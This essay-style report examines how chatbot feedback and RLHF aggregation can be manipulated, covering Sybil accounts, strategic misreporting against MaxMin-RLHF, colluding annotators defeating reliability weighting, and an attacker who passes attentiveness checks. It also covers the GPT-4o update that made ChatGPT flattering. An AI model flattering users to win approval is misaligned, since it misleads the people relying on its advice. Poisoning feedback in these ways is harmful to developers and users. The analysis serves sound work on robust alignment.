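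The table shows how this would handle an answer that group A likes and group B doesn't. Each group is half the population, but A casts 900 of the 1,000 votes. 90% of A's votes and 20% of B's are thumbs-up. The example assumes that the model learns each group's approval rate exactly.

| Votes received | All votes pooled | Predicted average for the population | Less favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|
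| Original 1,000 | 83% | 55% | 20% |
| With 8,100 more from A, also 90% thumbs-up | 89% | 55% | 20% |
| With 100 thumbs-up from fake members of B | 85% | 75% | 60% |

Extra votes from A don't change the predicted ratings, so a very active group no longer dominates. But 100 Sybil accounts that pass for members of B do far more damage than they would in a plain count. When few members of a group vote, prediction gives more influence to the accounts that appear to belong to it, whether or not they do.

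### Rewards that protect the worst-off group

A developer with separate scores for each group has to choose how to combine them. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is least satisfied. Under this rule, a larger group can't outvote a smaller one, but it can still gain influence by exaggerating its dissatisfaction.

MaxMin-RLHF chooses the answer whose lowest score from any group is highest, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a group can manipulate it by misreporting its preferences. Suppose group 1 values answer P at 0.9 and answer Q at 0.6, while group 2 values P at 0.5 and Q at 0.7. The method chooses Q, because Q's lowest score is 0.6 and P's is 0.5. If group 1 pretends to value Q at only 0.4, the method chooses P, which group 1 prefers.

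A softer rule multiplies the groups' scores. With two groups of equal size, an answer that both score 2 beats one that they score 3 and 1, because its product is 4 rather than 3, although the averages are equal. This rewards broad support without letting the least satisfied group alone decide the result, but a group can still lower an answer's product by understating its score.

### Making it pointless to lie

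A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three raters whose true ratings of an answer are 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The mean is 5. If the first rater reports 0, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 that rater wanted. The median stays at 6, so misreporting doesn't help that rater.

The median is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, so it does not protect against Sybil accounts. If the first rater opens two more accounts and honestly reports 3 from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3.

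Kleine Buening and colleagues studied the problem for chatbot training, where raters have preferences about many features of an answer. They proved that one strategic rater can make an existing method, designed to maximise average satisfaction, produce a model that is almost worthless to the group. In their worst case, the rater does this by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

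Complete protection can also greatly reduce average satisfaction. With *k* raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with only 1/*k* of the best achievable average, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof builds on a classic result about voting, which shows that only two basic kinds of rule are strategyproof when there are three or more options: either one fixed voter decides, or the rule ignores all but two options chosen in advance. Both kinds can give most people a terrible result.

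Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates from each rater's comparisons how much that person values every feature. It then takes the median for each feature and chooses the chatbot behaviour that does best under a pessimistic reading of the remaining uncertainty. If each rater makes *n* comparisons and answers have *d* features, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). For honest raters, the shortfall from the best result is at most roughly

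√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviour. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second grows with the number of people, so doubling it means that each person must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. The method therefore suits a modest panel of hard-working annotators much better than millions of users who each press a button twice a month.

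These are mathematical results for simple reward models and raters who lie independently. They do not cover coalitions, and a coalition of more than half the raters would control the median.

### Reliability weights for annotators

Other researchers give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, a method for data in which several people judge the same pair of answers. RGPO uses the votes to estimate which answer in each pair is better, then estimates how often each annotator picks the better answer. It repeats these steps, weighting votes by estimated reliability, until the results settle. Comparisons on which reliable annotators agree then have more influence on training. With five equally reliable annotators, a 3–2 split counts a little under 60% as much as a unanimous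 vote.

The researchers trained two small models on two datasets and added RGPO to three existing training methods. Most scores rose. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, one model's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. RGPO sometimes gave very low reliability scores to annotators who had judged only a few answers, because there was too little evidence about them.

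RGPO has no outside source for the right choice, so it is circular in the same way as Community Notes' rater filter. If three of the five annotators collude on many comparisons, the method can treat their choices as correct and mark the two honest annotators as unreliable.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, found a way to score ordinary users even when no two of them see the same answer. The company shows each user one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model, without identifying them. The chance that a user picks the strong model's answer is

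1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often careful people pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.9, a careful user should pick the strong model about 45 times out of 50, and someone who clicks at random about 25 times. The company then trains only on the votes of users who seem attentive.

In tests with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the original by one to six percentage points. The careless users clicked at random, which is much easier to detect than a campaign. Suppose an attacker votes carefully 45 times and uses the other five votes to promote a false claim that both models make equally often. The attacker still picks the strong model about 43 times and gets an attentiveness of 0.9, which gives no reason to drop them.

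Researchers have tested Community Notes against simulated groups of coordinated raters, but they have not tested any of these proposals that way. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention separate research that assumes an attacker has corrupted a fixed share of the training data. That assumption is closer to brigading, but the research uses neither bridging nor rater reputation.

### When flattery pleases everyone

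Ratings can also mislead a developer when nobody is attacking, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT too flattering. The update combined thumbs data with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

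Bridging removes support that comes from only one side, but flattery may appeal to both, since the wish for approval is not confined to one political camp. Suppose that in each of two opposing groups, 85% of users give a thumbs-up when the chatbot praises their plan and 65% when it points out a flaw. The lower of the two groups' approval rates is still 85% for praise and 65% for criticism, so a bridged score favours flattery just as a plain count does. OpenAI's account includes no comparison of users by viewpoint, so it can't confirm that the update appealed to all of them equally.

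Reputation would not have solved the problem either, because people who sincerely enjoy praise can be attentive and consistent raters. Asking a sample of users would not have solved it. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users before the launch, and their reactions seemed positive. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and had no specific test for flattery.

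A panel of strangers might do better, for a reason that has little to do with bridging. A user may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, while someone who reads the exchange later has no stake in the plan. This would have to be tested, and panels can have their own biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents the hypothesis that annotators' working conditions systematically affect which answers they prefer. If everyone on a panel works under the same pressure, their agreement may partly reflect that pressure.

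### Private histories and minority tastes

To estimate users' viewpoints or reliability, a company has to keep a record of how each person voted. For a chatbot, that record is attached to conversations about health, work or relationships, and a viewpoint score calculated from it could amount to a political profile. X publishes its contributors' ratings, but a chatbot company could hardly publish private conversations, so users would have to trust its calculations. Paid panels avoid much of this problem because annotators know they are supplying data, but showing them real users' prompts would require those users' consent or careful editing.

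Rewarding agreement can also remove tastes that are unusual but harmless. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Developers often make this worse by recording only the majority's choice. RGPO drops comparisons that it judges to be ties, which made up 29% of one dataset, compared with 12% under a simple vote. Some of these may reflect real differences in taste. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 makes the vote uninformative, and a lower one makes it count as evidence for the opposite choice. Reversing a vote is sensible if someone clicked the wrong button, but it could also count a sincere minority vote as support for the answer the voter rejected.

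One response is to stop looking for a single answer that suits everybody. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits up and goes to two restaurants. Developers could fit separate reward models to different groups, or let a chatbot offer several answers to a contested question. A faction's votes would then mostly affect the version its own members use, though an operator with Sybil accounts could join whichever group it wanted to influence. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting a chatbot to each user may reinforce what that person already believes.

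### Scoring raters without a later verdict

The Influence Limiter relies on a later judgment from the user. Chatbot ratings sometimes have an equivalent, such as when a program runs or a sum turns out to be wrong. A poem or advice about a quarrel has no such check, so later evidence can't show whether the people who liked the answer were right.

A company could instead check whether each rater answers consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings are not settled preferences, because people often make up an opinion when asked. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of whom to exclude can therefore change what a chatbot learns to refuse. Consistency is also easy to fake, since a script can give the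 same reply every time.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Someone who followed bad advice may rate it differently a month later, so a delayed rating could be used to check the earlier thumbs-up. But both ratings would come from the same person, and a month of flattery from the chatbot may have biased the second one.
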